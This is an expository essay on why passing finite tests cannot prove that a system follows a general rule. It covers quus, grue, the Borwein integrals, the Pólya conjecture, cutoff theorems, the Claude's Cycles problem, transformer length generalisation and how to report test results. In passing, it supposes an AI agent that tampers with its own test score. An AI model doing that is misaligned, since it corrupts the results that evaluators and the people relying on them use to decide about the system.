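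Testing at 57 would expose this rule, but Kripke redefines quus so that it matches addition for all numbers small enough for the person to have any tendency to add them, and differs only beyond that. Likewise, if *N* is the largest number a tester has tried, the rule "add the numbers if both are at most *N*, otherwise answer 5" passes every test. So do infinitely many others, with larger limits or different wrong answers.

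The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about prediction, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Choose a future time *t*. An object is *grue* if someone observes it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. It is *bleen* if someone observes it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Every emerald that anyone has observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" predicts that the first emerald dug up after *t* will be green, and "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. (No emerald has to change colour. The later ones would have been blue all along.)

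Both examples prove that a finite set of observations never logically implies a rule that covers infinitely many cases. More observations don't help by themselves, since a million green emeralds observed before *t* are also a million grue ones. But the examples don't prove that the rival rules are equally believable, and Kripke himself calls the quus proposal "absolutely wild". To prefer the ordinary rule, testers need a reason that works for machines.

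### Reasons to prefer the ordinary rule

The obvious reason is that plus is simpler, since quus needs an extra clause and an arbitrary number. Goodman replied that what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green is the complicated colour. They would define a green thing as one that is grue if someone first observed it before *t*, and bleen if not. Richard Swinburne, another philosopher, pointed out a real difference between green and grue. People can see that a thing is green without knowing the date, but they need the date to tell that it is grue.

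That is a good reason to expect green emeralds, but simplicity is a poor guide to which rule a program follows. In many programming languages, the built-in addition works only on numbers of a fixed width, and programmers must write extra code to add longer ones. The 128-bit adder is a version of quus that people do write, and it may be shorter than the school-rule program. A tester who assumed the adder follows the simplest rule could easily pick the wrong rule.

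Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any, so "green" is the better word to predict with. A program that an agent has just written has no such record. Testers can look at the record of similar programs instead, but many of those have failed on numbers too large for them, so that record may favour the rival hypothesis.

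The best reason to expect an adder to work at untested sizes is knowing how it works. Someone who reads the school-rule program can see that it sets no maximum length. According to the lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*, Kripke had two objections to this kind of answer. If a person claims to follow an algorithm, the sceptic can ask what she meant by its words. If she compares herself to a machine, the sceptic can reply that machines are finite and can break.

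The first objection is serious for a theory of meaning but much less so for a tester. What a program's instructions do depends on the programming language and the computer, which people have tested far more widely than any one adder. The second objection is correct. A long enough pair of numbers will fill any computer's memory, so strictly speaking every physical adder computes something like quus. Paul Boghossian's survey *The Rule-Following Considerations* explains that this matters to Kripke because, if "+" means plus, there are infinitely many truths about how to use it. A tester can call the adder's procedure general and state the memory limit separately.

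This works for programs that people can read. Testers of a large neural network depend much more on the passes themselves.

### A pattern that holds seven times and then fails

Kripke chose 57 arbitrarily, so one might hope that only artificial rules break this way. Majumdar and Trizac (2019), in *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals*, give a simple counterexample. Put some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at the same place inside. With one to five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. With six points, there are 31. The true formula for *n* points,

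$$\binom{n}{4}+\binom{n}{2}+1,$$

happens to match the doubling pattern up to *n* = 5.

A more striking case comes from the mathematicians David and Jonathan Borwein. Take the function sin(*x*)/*x*, multiply it by versions of itself stretched by 3, 5, 7 and so on, and find the area under the result:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\sin x}{x}\cdot\frac{\sin (x/3)}{x/3}\cdot\frac{\sin (x/5)}{x/5}\cdots\frac{\sin (x/m)}{x/m}\,dx.$$

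The integral is exactly π/2 for *m* = 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. For *m* = 15, it is about 0.499999999992646π. Schmid (2014) reports in *Two curious integrals and a graphic proof* that a researcher who checked this with algebra software concluded that the software had a bug.

Majumdar and Trizac explain the break with a random walk. A huge crowd starts at 0 on a line. In the first step, each person moves a random distance of up to 1 left or right, all distances being equally likely. This spreads the crowd evenly between −1 and 1, with a density of 1/2. In the second step, each person moves up to 1/3 either way, in the third up to 1/5, and so on, with one step for each factor in the integral. The integral equals π times the density of the crowd at 0 after the last step.

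The second step leaves the density at 0 unchanged because people are spread evenly around 0, so as many arrive there as leave. The density falls only near the edges, where people move out into empty space. This thinning spreads inwards by at most 1/3 in the second step and 1/5 in the third. The density at 0 therefore stays at 1/2, and the integral at π/2, until the maximum distances for the second and later steps add up to more than 1.

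| Last factor | 1/3 + 1/5 + … up to this factor | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | π/2 |
| 5 | 0.533 | π/2 |
| 7 | 0.676 | π/2 |
| 9 | 0.787 | π/2 |
| 11 | 0.878 | π/2 |
| 13 | 0.955 | π/2 |
| 15 | 1.022 | slightly less than π/2 |

The total first exceeds 1 when the factor with 15 is included, by about 0.022. *Surprising Sinc Sums and Integrals* (Baillie, Borwein and Borwein, 2007) gives an exact formula for the integral's shortfall from π/2. The shortfall is so small because the formula contains the 0.022 excess raised to the seventh power. The integral at 15 matches π/2 to 11 significant digits, so a test that compared only ten digits would miss the failure even if it included this case.

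If an AI agent had to write a program to compute this integral, a program that always returned π/2 would pass every test with one to seven factors.

### More rungs or the mechanism

Related patterns break much later, for similar reasons. Schmid multiplies the Borwein integrals by 2 cos *x*. The value is again π/2, but it now changes only when the sum of the later steps, 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + …, exceeds 2, which first happens at the factor with 113. A tester who checked every case up to the factor with 99 would have 50 passes and no sign of the break, though someone who knew the mechanism could find it by adding the fractions.

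Baillie and colleagues compare the integral with the sum of the same product evaluated at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sum is exactly 1/2 less than the integral for products up to the factor with 80,497. This relation fails for every longer product, because the steps, including the first, then add up to more than 2π. The first error is smaller than 10<sup>−226,576</sup>, far too small for ordinary calculation to reveal. When they replaced the odd numbers with the primes, the relation first failed at about 10<sup>176</sup> factors. *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (Baillie, 2011) gives a formula that holds up to about *N* = 10<sup>102,832,732,165</sup> and fails for all larger *N*.

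The mechanism can also show that a pattern never breaks. If the stretching factors are the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the later steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, and their sum never exceeds about 0.645. The integral is therefore π/2 for any number of factors. Nobody could distinguish this series from one that fails after 10<sup>176</sup> factors by looking only at passes.

### A counterexample past 906 million

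The Pólya conjecture, which goes back to a 1919 paper by George Pólya, states that for every *n* above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. For *n* = 10, exactly half have an odd number: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8.

*A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function* (Tanaka, 1980) examines a running total that adds 1 for each whole number with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and subtracts 1 for each with an odd number. Pólya's conjecture amounts to the claim that this total never rises above zero after *n* = 1. Tanaka found that it first does so at *n* = 906,150,257.

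By then, mathematicians had known for 22 years that the conjecture was false. C. Brian Haselgrove disproved it in 1958 without finding a specific counterexample, and estimated that one lay near 1.845 × 10<sup>361</sup>. Two years later, R. Sherman Lehman found one at 906,180,359. Haselgrove had shown by theory alone that the pattern breaks, but his estimate was far larger than the number where it first does. For the Borwein integrals, the random walk gives the exact condition for the break.

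The failures are also easy to miss. They cluster between 906,150,257 and 906,488,079, a range of about 338,000 numbers, and even there the total never exceeds 829. A series of tests that starts at 1 and doubles the size each time skips this range, going from about 537 million to 1,074 million. Passing at a large size therefore doesn't guarantee success at the smaller sizes that were skipped.

### How hard the test was to pass

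The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the test was *severe*. A test is severe if the system would probably have failed it if the claim were false.

Suppose the adder gets 25 random 41-digit sums right. If its true failure rate were 20% or more, there would be at least a 99.6% chance of seeing a failure, so the test is very severe for the claim that the rate is below 20%, and the passes strongly support that claim. The corresponding chance is 72% for the claim that the rate is below 5%, and only 22% for the claim that it is below 1%, so the passes barely support the 1% claim.

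Severity also depends on how the claim might be false. If the worry is that the adder is really the 128-bit program, a test at 30 digits has no severity because that program would pass it, but a single sum at 41 digits is as severe as possible because the program would fail it. A test also has almost no severity if the developers would have kept patching the adder until it passed.

The adder might fail at 321 digits, which would make the claim that it can add numbers of any length false. A ladder of tests that stops at 320 digits cannot detect that failure. One response is to make narrower claims, such as "this is not the 128-bit program", and test each of them severely. Another is to give every rival hypothesis a probability before the test and update it afterwards. Mayo criticizes assigning probabilities to hypotheses in this way, but the calculation clearly shows which rivals a pass rules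 out.

### Three rivals on one ladder

Suppose the testers consider four possibilities. The adder may use the 20 column tables, the 128-bit program, a program with room for 1,000 digits, or the school rule. From what they know about how developers build adders, they give these probabilities of 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of each hypothesis *h* after a pass:

$$P(h \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(h)\,P(\text{pass} \mid h)}{\sum_i P(h_i)\,P(\text{pass} \mid h_i)}.$$

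Each of these adders either always passes at a given length or always fails, so *P*(pass | *h*) is 1 or 0. A pass rules out every adder that would have failed, and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion until they add up to 100%.

| After passes at | Column tables | 128-bit program | 1,000-digit program | School rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lengths yet | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 6, 13 and 20 digits | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
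| 21 digits | 0% | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 24, 27 and 30 digits | 0% | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 41 digits | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 80, 161 and 320 digits | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Only two of the eleven rungs change how likely each explanation is. The school rule remains four times as likely as the 1,000-digit program after the last pass, because both predict every result on the ladder. To tell them apart, the testers need to try a sum with more than 1,000 digits or read the code.

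A pass doesn't rule out a rival explanation that predicts only occasional failures. Suppose the adder either follows the school rule or is a neural network that gets 5% of the sums wrong at some tested size, and the testers think the two are equally likely. The network would have a 28% chance of getting 25 sums in a row right. If the adder does so, the probability that it is the network falls from 50% to 22%.

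A pass at 1,001 digits would raise the school rule to 100% in the table, but only because the testers listed no rival that breaks later. They also left out an agent that tampers with its score, which no pass would remove. A more careful list keeps some probability for rivals that break at larger sizes. If *g* is the initial probability of a general rule, and *r* is the total initial probability of all the rivals that would have passed every test so far, the general rule now has probability

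$$\frac{g}{g+r}.$$

With *g* = 40% and *r* = 10%, this gives the 80% in the table. If further rungs reduce *r* to 1%, it rises to 97.6%. Someone who is certain that every such program has a fixed limit sets *g* to zero, and no number of passes will change their mind. For everyone else, passing another rung raises the probability only to the extent that it rules out rivals they took seriously, and some doubt remains unless they can prove that success up to a certain size guarantees success at every size.

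## When a finite number of sizes is enough

Passing a finite number of tests proves a system correct at every size only if something else limits the rules it could be following. Suppose a tester knows that the adder's rule belongs to a certain class, and that every wrong rule in that class fails on some case of size *N* or less. Then passing every case up to size *N* proves that the adder is correct at every size. A parameter value with this property is called a *cutoff*. The tester's knowledge of the class has to come from reading the program, knowing how it was built, or a theorem about the task, because passing the tests can't provide it.

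### Five values that fix a curve

Polynomials are the simplest example. A polynomial of degree at most *d* is fixed by its values at any *d* + 1 points. If two such polynomials agree at *d* + 1 points, their difference is zero at those points. But a polynomial of degree at most *d* can't be zero at more than *d* points unless it is zero everywhere, so the two are the same.

Knowing the degree matters in the example of the circle divided by lines, where the counts of regions run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 31. Someone who knew in advance that the answer is a polynomial of degree at most 4 could have worked out the 31 from the first five counts. The differences between those counts are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Taking differences again gives 1, 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, and finally 1. For a polynomial of degree at most 4, that last row is constant, so its next entry is also 1. Adding this 1 to the last entry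 of the row above gives 3, and repeating the step for each earlier row gives 7, 15 and then 31.

If the limit on the degree is 5 instead of 4, the same five counts don't constrain the sixth. The expression (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) is zero at all five sizes, so adding any multiple of it to the polynomial leaves the values there unchanged. Adding 1/120 of it gives 32 at *n* = 6 instead of 31.

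The values at any five sizes determine a polynomial of degree 4, so five sizes between 1,000 and a million work no better than the sizes 1 to 5.

### A checker with three states

A *finite automaton* is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state, and it accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

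An automaton can check binary addition. It reads the two numbers and the proposed answer, written under one another, column by column from right to left. Each column holds three bits, so there are eight possible columns. The automaton needs only three states: "correct so far, no carry", "correct so far, carry 1" and "wrong". It accepts if it ends in "correct so far, no carry".

Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) explain in *Remarks on Separating Words* that if two automata with *m* and *n* states differ on any string, they differ on one of length at most *m* + *n* − 2. No smaller bound works in general.

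Suppose an AI agent writes a checker for binary sums, and the tester knows the checker is an automaton with at most three states. The tester then needs to try only the 4,681 strings of up to four columns, including the empty string. If the checker gets them all right, it will also be right about sums with a million columns.

One proof, which *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) also uses, treats the two automata as a single machine with *m* + *n* states:

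1. Sort the states into two groups, accepting and non-accepting. If one group is empty, both automata accept everything or both accept nothing, so they agree.
2. Split the groups by what happens after one more symbol. Two states stay together only if every symbol leads them into the same group.
3. Repeat. If a round splits no group, no later round will split one either, so states that are still together agree on strings of every length.
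4. There are two groups at the start and at most *m* + *n* at the end, and each useful round adds at least one. The splitting therefore stops after at most *m* + *n* − 2 rounds, and each round corresponds to one more symbol.

The guarantee requires testing every string up to the bound, and the number of strings grows quickly with length. If the agent's checker could have 20 states, the tester has to try every string of up to 21 columns, or about 10<sup>19</sup> strings. An ordinary program with a kilobyte of memory can have around 2<sup>8000</sup> states. The bound is useless for such a program unless someone reads the code and finds that it uses only a few of those states.

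### How long the training inputs must be

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ask the same question about learning. A learner sees every string up to length *N*, each labelled "accept" or "reject" by an unknown rule. The question is how large *N* must be for the learner to find a rule that labels strings of every length correctly.

The answer depends on the *length complexity* of a class of rules. For rules of complexity at most *c*, this is the smallest *N* such that any two different rules disagree on some string of length *N* or less. A rule's complexity might be the number of states in an automaton or the length of a program.

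Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible learner tries the rules in order, starting with the simplest, and returns the first one that fits the data. Data with strings up to the length complexity rule out every wrong rule of complexity at most *c*. If all the strings are shorter than that, two different rules can fit all the data, and any learner will be wrong about one of them.

This learner has unlimited computing time, and real networks don't learn this way, but a tester can still use the length complexity. If a system's rule and the correct rule both have complexity at most *c*, and the system passes on every string no longer than the length complexity, the two rules are the same.

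| Class of rules | Measure of complexity | Length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Number of states, *c* | 2*c* − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | Length of the description, *c* | No computable bound |
| One-layer C-RASP programs (restricted) | Largest constant, *T* | Proportional to *T*² |
| Two-layer C-RASP programs (restricted) | Largest constant, *T*, and number of counters in the first layer, *K* | *T* to a power that grows in proportion to *K* |

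A *context-free grammar* is a set of replacement rules that generates strings, such as all correctly nested brackets. For any *c*, there are only finitely many grammars of complexity *c*, so some length is always enough. "No computable bound" means no algorithm can take any *c* and return a length that is certain to be enough.

Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can decide, for all grammars, whether two of them generate the same strings. It follows that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for all grammars, because one could then decide whether two grammars are equivalent by comparing them on every string up to that length. Conversely, if an algorithm can tell whether any two rules in a class are equivalent, one can calculate a sufficient length for rules up to complexity *c* by listing every pair of them, finding the shortest string on which each unequal pair disagrees,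 and taking the length of the longest of these strings.

### Why the complexity must be known

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a simplest-first learner eventually settles on the right rule for a very wide range of classes. Without a limit on complexity, however, the learner can't determine when it has done so. In Chen and colleagues' example, the class of all finite sets of strings, the true set could always contain a string longer than any the learner has seen. If the learner is given a maximum complexity *c* for the rule, and the class has a computable bound, it can calculate when to stop.

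The claim that the adder has complexity at most *c* needs its own evidence. An adder with an extra clause that takes effect at 321 digits may be only slightly more complex than one without it. Setting *c* high enough to allow that clause also makes the required tests longer.

### Programs that count

C-RASP is a small programming language that researchers use to study what transformers, the networks behind most language models, can compute. A C-RASP program counts how many symbols up to the current position meet a condition, then adds and compares the counts. Deciding whether a string contains more *a*'s than *b*'s takes one layer of counting. Checking that brackets balance and are never nested more than four deep takes two layers, because the program must compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets at every position and then confirm that no position failed.

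Large constants can delay a difference between two rules. Consider a one-layer program that accepts a string of 0s and 1s if

$$1000 \times (\text{number of 1s}) > 999 \times (\text{length}) + 1000.$$

This program rejects every string of up to 1,000 symbols, just as a program that rejects everything would, but it accepts a string of 1,001 ones.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the full C-RASP language has no computable bound, even with two layers. The paper shows how to turn any equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution. To represent *x* × *y* = *z*, for example, the string repeats blocks of equal length, and the program checks them by comparing counts. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If the bound were computable, trying every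 string up to it would therefore decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this.

This result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' bound for two layers, because their restricted class has no constant terms. For instance, that class can't express the condition that brackets are at most four deep.

Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. For transformers that round all their numbers this way, including those inside attention, Yang and colleagues find a computable bound, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. A one-layer transformer with *p* bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2<sup>p</sup> *a*'s. With 20 bits, it rejects every string of up to 1,048,575 symbols.

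*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the estimated number of training examples for this class from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the shortest program. These worst-case estimates show that a small network's behavior can change at an enormous length with no sign of this at shorter lengths, but not that ordinary training produces such networks.

### Cutoffs for any number of processes

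Engineers who verify protocols, the rules by which separate computer processes cooperate, have a similar problem. A protocol has to work for any number of processes, but a verification program can exhaustively check only a system with a fixed number.

In a *token ring*, identical processes form a circle and pass a token from one to the next. Only the process that holds the token may use a shared resource, such as a printer. E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved in *Reasoning about Rings* (1995) that such systems have small cutoffs. For properties of pairs of processes, such as "no two processes ever print at the same time", checking rings of up to four processes is enough.

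The other processes have very little effect on the pair. The token leaves one process in the pair, passes through the others for a while, and then reaches the second. A hundred processes in between have the same effect as one, so a ring of four is enough, since it has room for the pair and one other process on each side.

This argument works only if the token carries no information, every process eventually passes it on, and the property does not depend on the exact number of steps. If the token could carry a number, the processes could use it to count themselves and then behave differently in a ring of 1,000 than in a smaller one.

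No general method can find a cutoff for every system. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved this in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986). The idea is to take any program and build a family of systems in which the system of size *n* runs the program for *n* steps and raises an alarm if the program stops. Every system in the family is free of alarms exactly when the program runs forever, and Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs forever. If the program stops after a million steps, the systems pass at every size below a million and fail at every size from a million up. Researchers therefore have to prove cutoffs for particular classes of system, as Emerson and Namjoshi did for token rings.

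### Claude's Cycles

A mathematical problem from 2026 went through all the stages, from a few passed tests to a proof. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how an AI model solved part of a problem that Knuth had come across while writing a volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

The points of an *m* × *m* × *m* cube have coordinates *i*, *j* and *k*, each from 0 to *m* − 1. Three one-way streets leave every point, one for each coordinate. A street raises its coordinate by 1, or returns it to 0 if it is already *m* − 1. The task is to divide all the streets into three round trips, each of which visits every point exactly once. For *m* = 3, there are 27 points and 81 streets.

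The task is impossible for *m* = 2. Knuth had solved it for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for each size from 4 to 16. These results made it very likely that solutions exist at all larger sizes, but didn't provide a method for finding them.

Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and told it to record each attempt before starting the next. Simple formulas and a brute-force search failed. The model then sorted the points into layers by *s*, the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*, so that every street leads from one layer to the next. Its 27th attempt produced three trips that each visited every point, at every size from 3 to 9, but the trips conflicted with one another at 3(*m* − 1) points. A test that checked each trip separately would have passed this attempt at all seven sizes.

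The 31st attempt, about an hour after the start, was a short program that worked at sizes 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Its first trip follows these rules:

- If *s* = 0, raise *i* when *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *k*.
- If *s* is between 0 and *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *j*.
- If *s* = *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = 0, and otherwise raise *j*.

Stappers tested the program at every odd size up to 101, and it worked each time. The 45 odd sizes from 13 to 101 were larger than any the model had checked, so these passes were evidence that the program extrapolated. Knuth called it reasonable to conclude that the odd case was solved, but he still wanted a proof, and he found one.

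For the first trip, his proof starts from the fact that *i* changes only when *s* = 0 and *j* = *m* − 1. The trip must therefore visit all *m*² points with one value of *i* before moving to the next. While *i* = 0, *k* is 2 higher each time the trip returns to the layer *s* = 0. Steps of 2 around a circle of *m* positions reach every position when *m* is odd, but only half of them when *m* is even. For *m* = 5, the values of *k* are 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1. For *m* = 4, the trip leaves *i* = 0 after visiting 8 of the 16 points.

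Similar arguments cover the remaining values of *i* and the other two trips. Kim Morrison then formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

### A ladder with a known cutoff

The moves in Claude's program depend only on whether *i*, *j* and *s* are 0, *m* − 1 or something in between. Knuth calls any program of this kind "Claude-like". At size 3, the values 0, 1 and 2 already cover all three possibilities, so the program's behaviour there determines what it does at every larger size. To extend a trip from size 3, one treats 0 as 0, *m* − 1 as 2 and everything in between as 1, then copies the move from the smaller trip.

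This extension doesn't always work. One trip that visits all 27 points at size 3 returns to its start after only 75 of the 125 points at size 5. Knuth counted how many trips survive at each size:

| Sizes passed | Number of trips | Share that work at every odd size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11,502 | 8.7% |
| 3 and 5 | 1,012 | 98.4% |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 996 | 100% |

Testers rarely know what share of the systems that pass at a given size are general. In this class, a pass at size 3 is weak evidence of generality and a pass at size 5 is strong evidence, although 16 trips pass at 5 and fail at 7. No trip that passes at 7 fails at a larger odd size, so 7 is a cutoff for this class.

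A full solution needs three trips that use different streets. Of the 4,554 solutions at size 3, 760 use only trips that extend to all odd sizes. Knuth proves that a Claude-like program works at every odd size exactly when all three of its trips extend this way. So once Claude's program had passed at 3, 5 and 7, it was certain to succeed at every odd size. The 47 passes from 9 to 101 were redundant, but nobody knew that when Stappers ran the tests. Nor can one infer the cutoff from the counts alone, because a few more trips could have failed at 9 or at 99.

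The percentages also give every trip equal weight. An AI model doesn't choose trips at random, so 98.4% isn't the chance that a model's program is general if it passes at 5.

The cutoff applies only to Claude-like programs. If someone added a special rule for points with *i* = 60, the new program would match Claude's at every size up to 60, because no such points exist at those sizes, but it might fail at 61. The program is only a few lines long, so a reader can quickly check whether it contains such a rule. This check, together with three tests and Knuth's theorem, establishes more than any number of tests alone.

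### Even sizes needed another construction

A method can succeed at every odd size and still fail at every even size. Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, gives an example. The construction starts with one trip that always raises coordinate *i*, another that always raises *j* and a third that always raises *k*. This produces many short loops instead of three full trips. The construction then repeatedly picks two of the three trips' sets of streets and exchanges their streets at a suitable group of points.

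Five exchanges produce a solution at every odd size, but no number of exchanges can produce one at an even size. Each exchange preserves a quantity that, at even sizes, is +1 at the start and −1 for any solution.

Claude Opus 4.6 found separate solutions at sizes 4, 6 and 8 but got stuck without finding a general pattern. On 4 March 2026, Ho Boon Suan told Knuth about a program GPT-5.3-Codex had written for even sizes from 8 upwards. He had tested it at every even size from 8 to 200 and at some random even sizes between 400 and 2,000 (the cube at size 2,000 has eight billion points).

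Two days later, GPT-5.4 Pro produced *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), and Knuth described the proof as apparently flawless. The program uses the same simple rule in every layer except the last two. The proof tracks each trip only when it returns to layer *s* = 0.

Part of the proof needs separate arguments for *m*/2 even and *m*/2 odd. Tests at 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on would never include a size where *m*/2 is odd. Ho's tests at every even size covered both cases many times, which made them much better evidence than tests at a few very large powers of two would have been.

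Park independently proved that a solution exists at every size from 3 upwards and formalised the construction in Lean. His proof also treats odd and even sizes differently, and handles size 4 separately with an explicit solution.

### Predicting which tasks transformers extend

Researchers usually can't read a trained transformer's rule the way they can read Claude's program, so they have tried to predict from the task itself whether a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones.

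The best-known prediction is the *RASP-L conjecture*, which Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 and supported with experiments on small transformers. It is that transformers tend to extend a task to greater lengths if a short program in RASP-L, a language related to C-RASP, can solve the task for all lengths. The conjecture would explain why making a model larger often doesn't help. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to add 15-digit numbers, all failed at 20 digits.

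Xinting Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a formal theory. They proved that an idealised learning procedure eventually generalises to all lengths on any task that C-RASP can express. They also showed that C-RASP can't express *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. An automaton needs only two states to compute parity, but transformers trained on short strings generalise very poorly to longer ones. A task can therefore be very simple for one kind of system and hard for another, so testers need a measure of complexity that suits the system they are testing.

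The theory guarantees success once the training strings are long enough, but it doesn't specify that length. Yang and colleagues later showed that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for all of C-RASP. This makes the theory hard to test. If a transformer trained on strings of length 50 fails at 100, the theory may be wrong, or the training strings may have been too short. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* argues that the missing bound leads to paradoxes, and uses computable bounds to predict when transformers will extend a task to longer strings in a reasonable amount of time.

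Experiments support a weaker claim, that the theory helps predict which tasks transformers extend further. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) calls it well established that transformers extend tasks strongly when a fixed-precision transformer can express them. Yang and colleagues describe experiments in which transformers extended tasks from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but say that performance always declines at long enough lengths. The networks were large and precise enough to represent the correct rule, so the decline came from what they had learned.

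## How to report results beyond the range

Claude's program for odd sizes was eventually proved correct, but most systems never are. Their testers have only a finite list of passes and failures to describe to people who will act on it. They would be claiming more than they know if they wrote "It can add numbers of any length", but the safe report, "It got 275 sums right", leaves out what they ran the tests to learn.

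### What "consistent with" means

Testers can describe their results as *consistent with general ability* if no tested case contradicts the claim that the system follows a general rule. A case contradicts the claim if the problem has a solution and the system had enough time, memory and room for its answer but still got it wrong. For example, a dropped carry in a 12-digit sum contradicts the claim, but a failure on a 100-digit sum that doesn't fit into a 60-character field does not.

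If a system makes occasional slips, the testers can make a weaker claim, such as "it gets 99% of sums right at every length." One wrong answer in 25 doesn't contradict this, because a system that accurate would make at least one mistake in 22% of batches of 25. It would make two or more in under 3% of them, so two wrong answers are strong evidence against the claim.

One objection to calling results "consistent with general ability" is that almost any result fits that description. A single correct sum does, and so does having run no tests at all. Passing at every length up to 320 digits is consistent both with general ability and with a program that has room for only 1,000 digits. Many readers will also take the phrase to mean "probably general".

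The phrase "consistent with a general rule" means little on its own, so testers can add which rival explanations their tests ruled out and which remain. For the adder, they could write: "The results are consistent with a general rule. They rule out the column tables, which fail at 21 digits, and the 128-bit program, which fails at 41. They don't rule out a program with room for 1,000 digits." After a single correct 5-digit sum, testers would have no ruled-out explanations to list, and readers could see how little the phrase meant.

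No list of rivals is ever complete, as the quus example showed, so testers should include those that someone has reason to expect, such as fixed widths and limits on carrying. A reader who thinks of another rival can check it against the published results.

### Five grades of claim

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed at these values | "It got 25 of 25 random 41-digit sums right." | Correct scoring and a complete record of the runs |
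| Consistent with a general rule | "No result up to 320 digits contradicts a general rule." | A held-out ladder that includes unequal and extreme cases, and a harmless cause for any failure |
| Favoured over named rivals | "The school rule fits the results, and the column tables and the 128-bit program don't." | For each rival, a test that the system passed and the rival would probably have failed |
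| Established within a stated class | "If this checker has at most three states, it is right about sums of every length." | A theorem that gives a cutoff, the passes that the theorem requires, and evidence that the system belongs to the class |
| Proved | "This program adds numbers of any length correctly, given enough memory." | A proof about the actual code, preferably one that a computer has checked |

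Passing more tests can raise a claim to the third grade at most, because the fourth and fifth also require a theorem or a proof. The perfect record in the paper on arbitrary-length addition supports a claim of the first grade, and perhaps the second, but not the claim in the paper's title. The claim that Claude's program works for odd sizes had reached the third grade when Stappers finished testing the program, and Knuth's proof raised it to the fifth.

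### What a report must contain

Readers can judge whether a claim has the right grade only if they have the facts behind it. A report should give:

- the development range and how the testers established it, since "1 to 20 digits, from the agent's complete log" is better evidence than "1 to 20 digits, according to the developers"
- the rungs, and whether the testers fixed them before or after they saw any results
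- the number of trials at each rung, with an interval for the failure rate
- the results for unequal and extreme cases, in rows of their own
- the limits on time, memory, output and tools
- the number of attempts and training seeds, including any that the developers discarded
- every failure, with its diagnosis or the word "unexplained"
- the largest value tested, in the summary as well as in the details

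Reports on commercial models should also state which questions the testers did not examine and who could edit the text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did both in its September 2026 summary of tests of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR states that it did not try to determine whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies or had particular alignment properties. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text.

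### How a single average misleads

Suppose testers run two adders at eleven lengths from 6 to 320 digits. One gets everything right up to 80 digits and everything wrong at 161 and 320. The other gets about 82% right at every length. Both average 82%, but the first is the better choice for adding 30-digit numbers and the second for 320-digit numbers. As with the multiplication program, the average also depends on the mix of tests. Adding ten more lengths below 20 digits would raise the first adder's average to 90%.

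Success rates can vary widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its own coding agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by kind of task, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A manager who knew only an overall rate would check the monitoring too closely and the code for running models too little.

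### METR's time horizons

METR publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI models can complete. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The size parameter is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and a model's *50% time horizon* is the length at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

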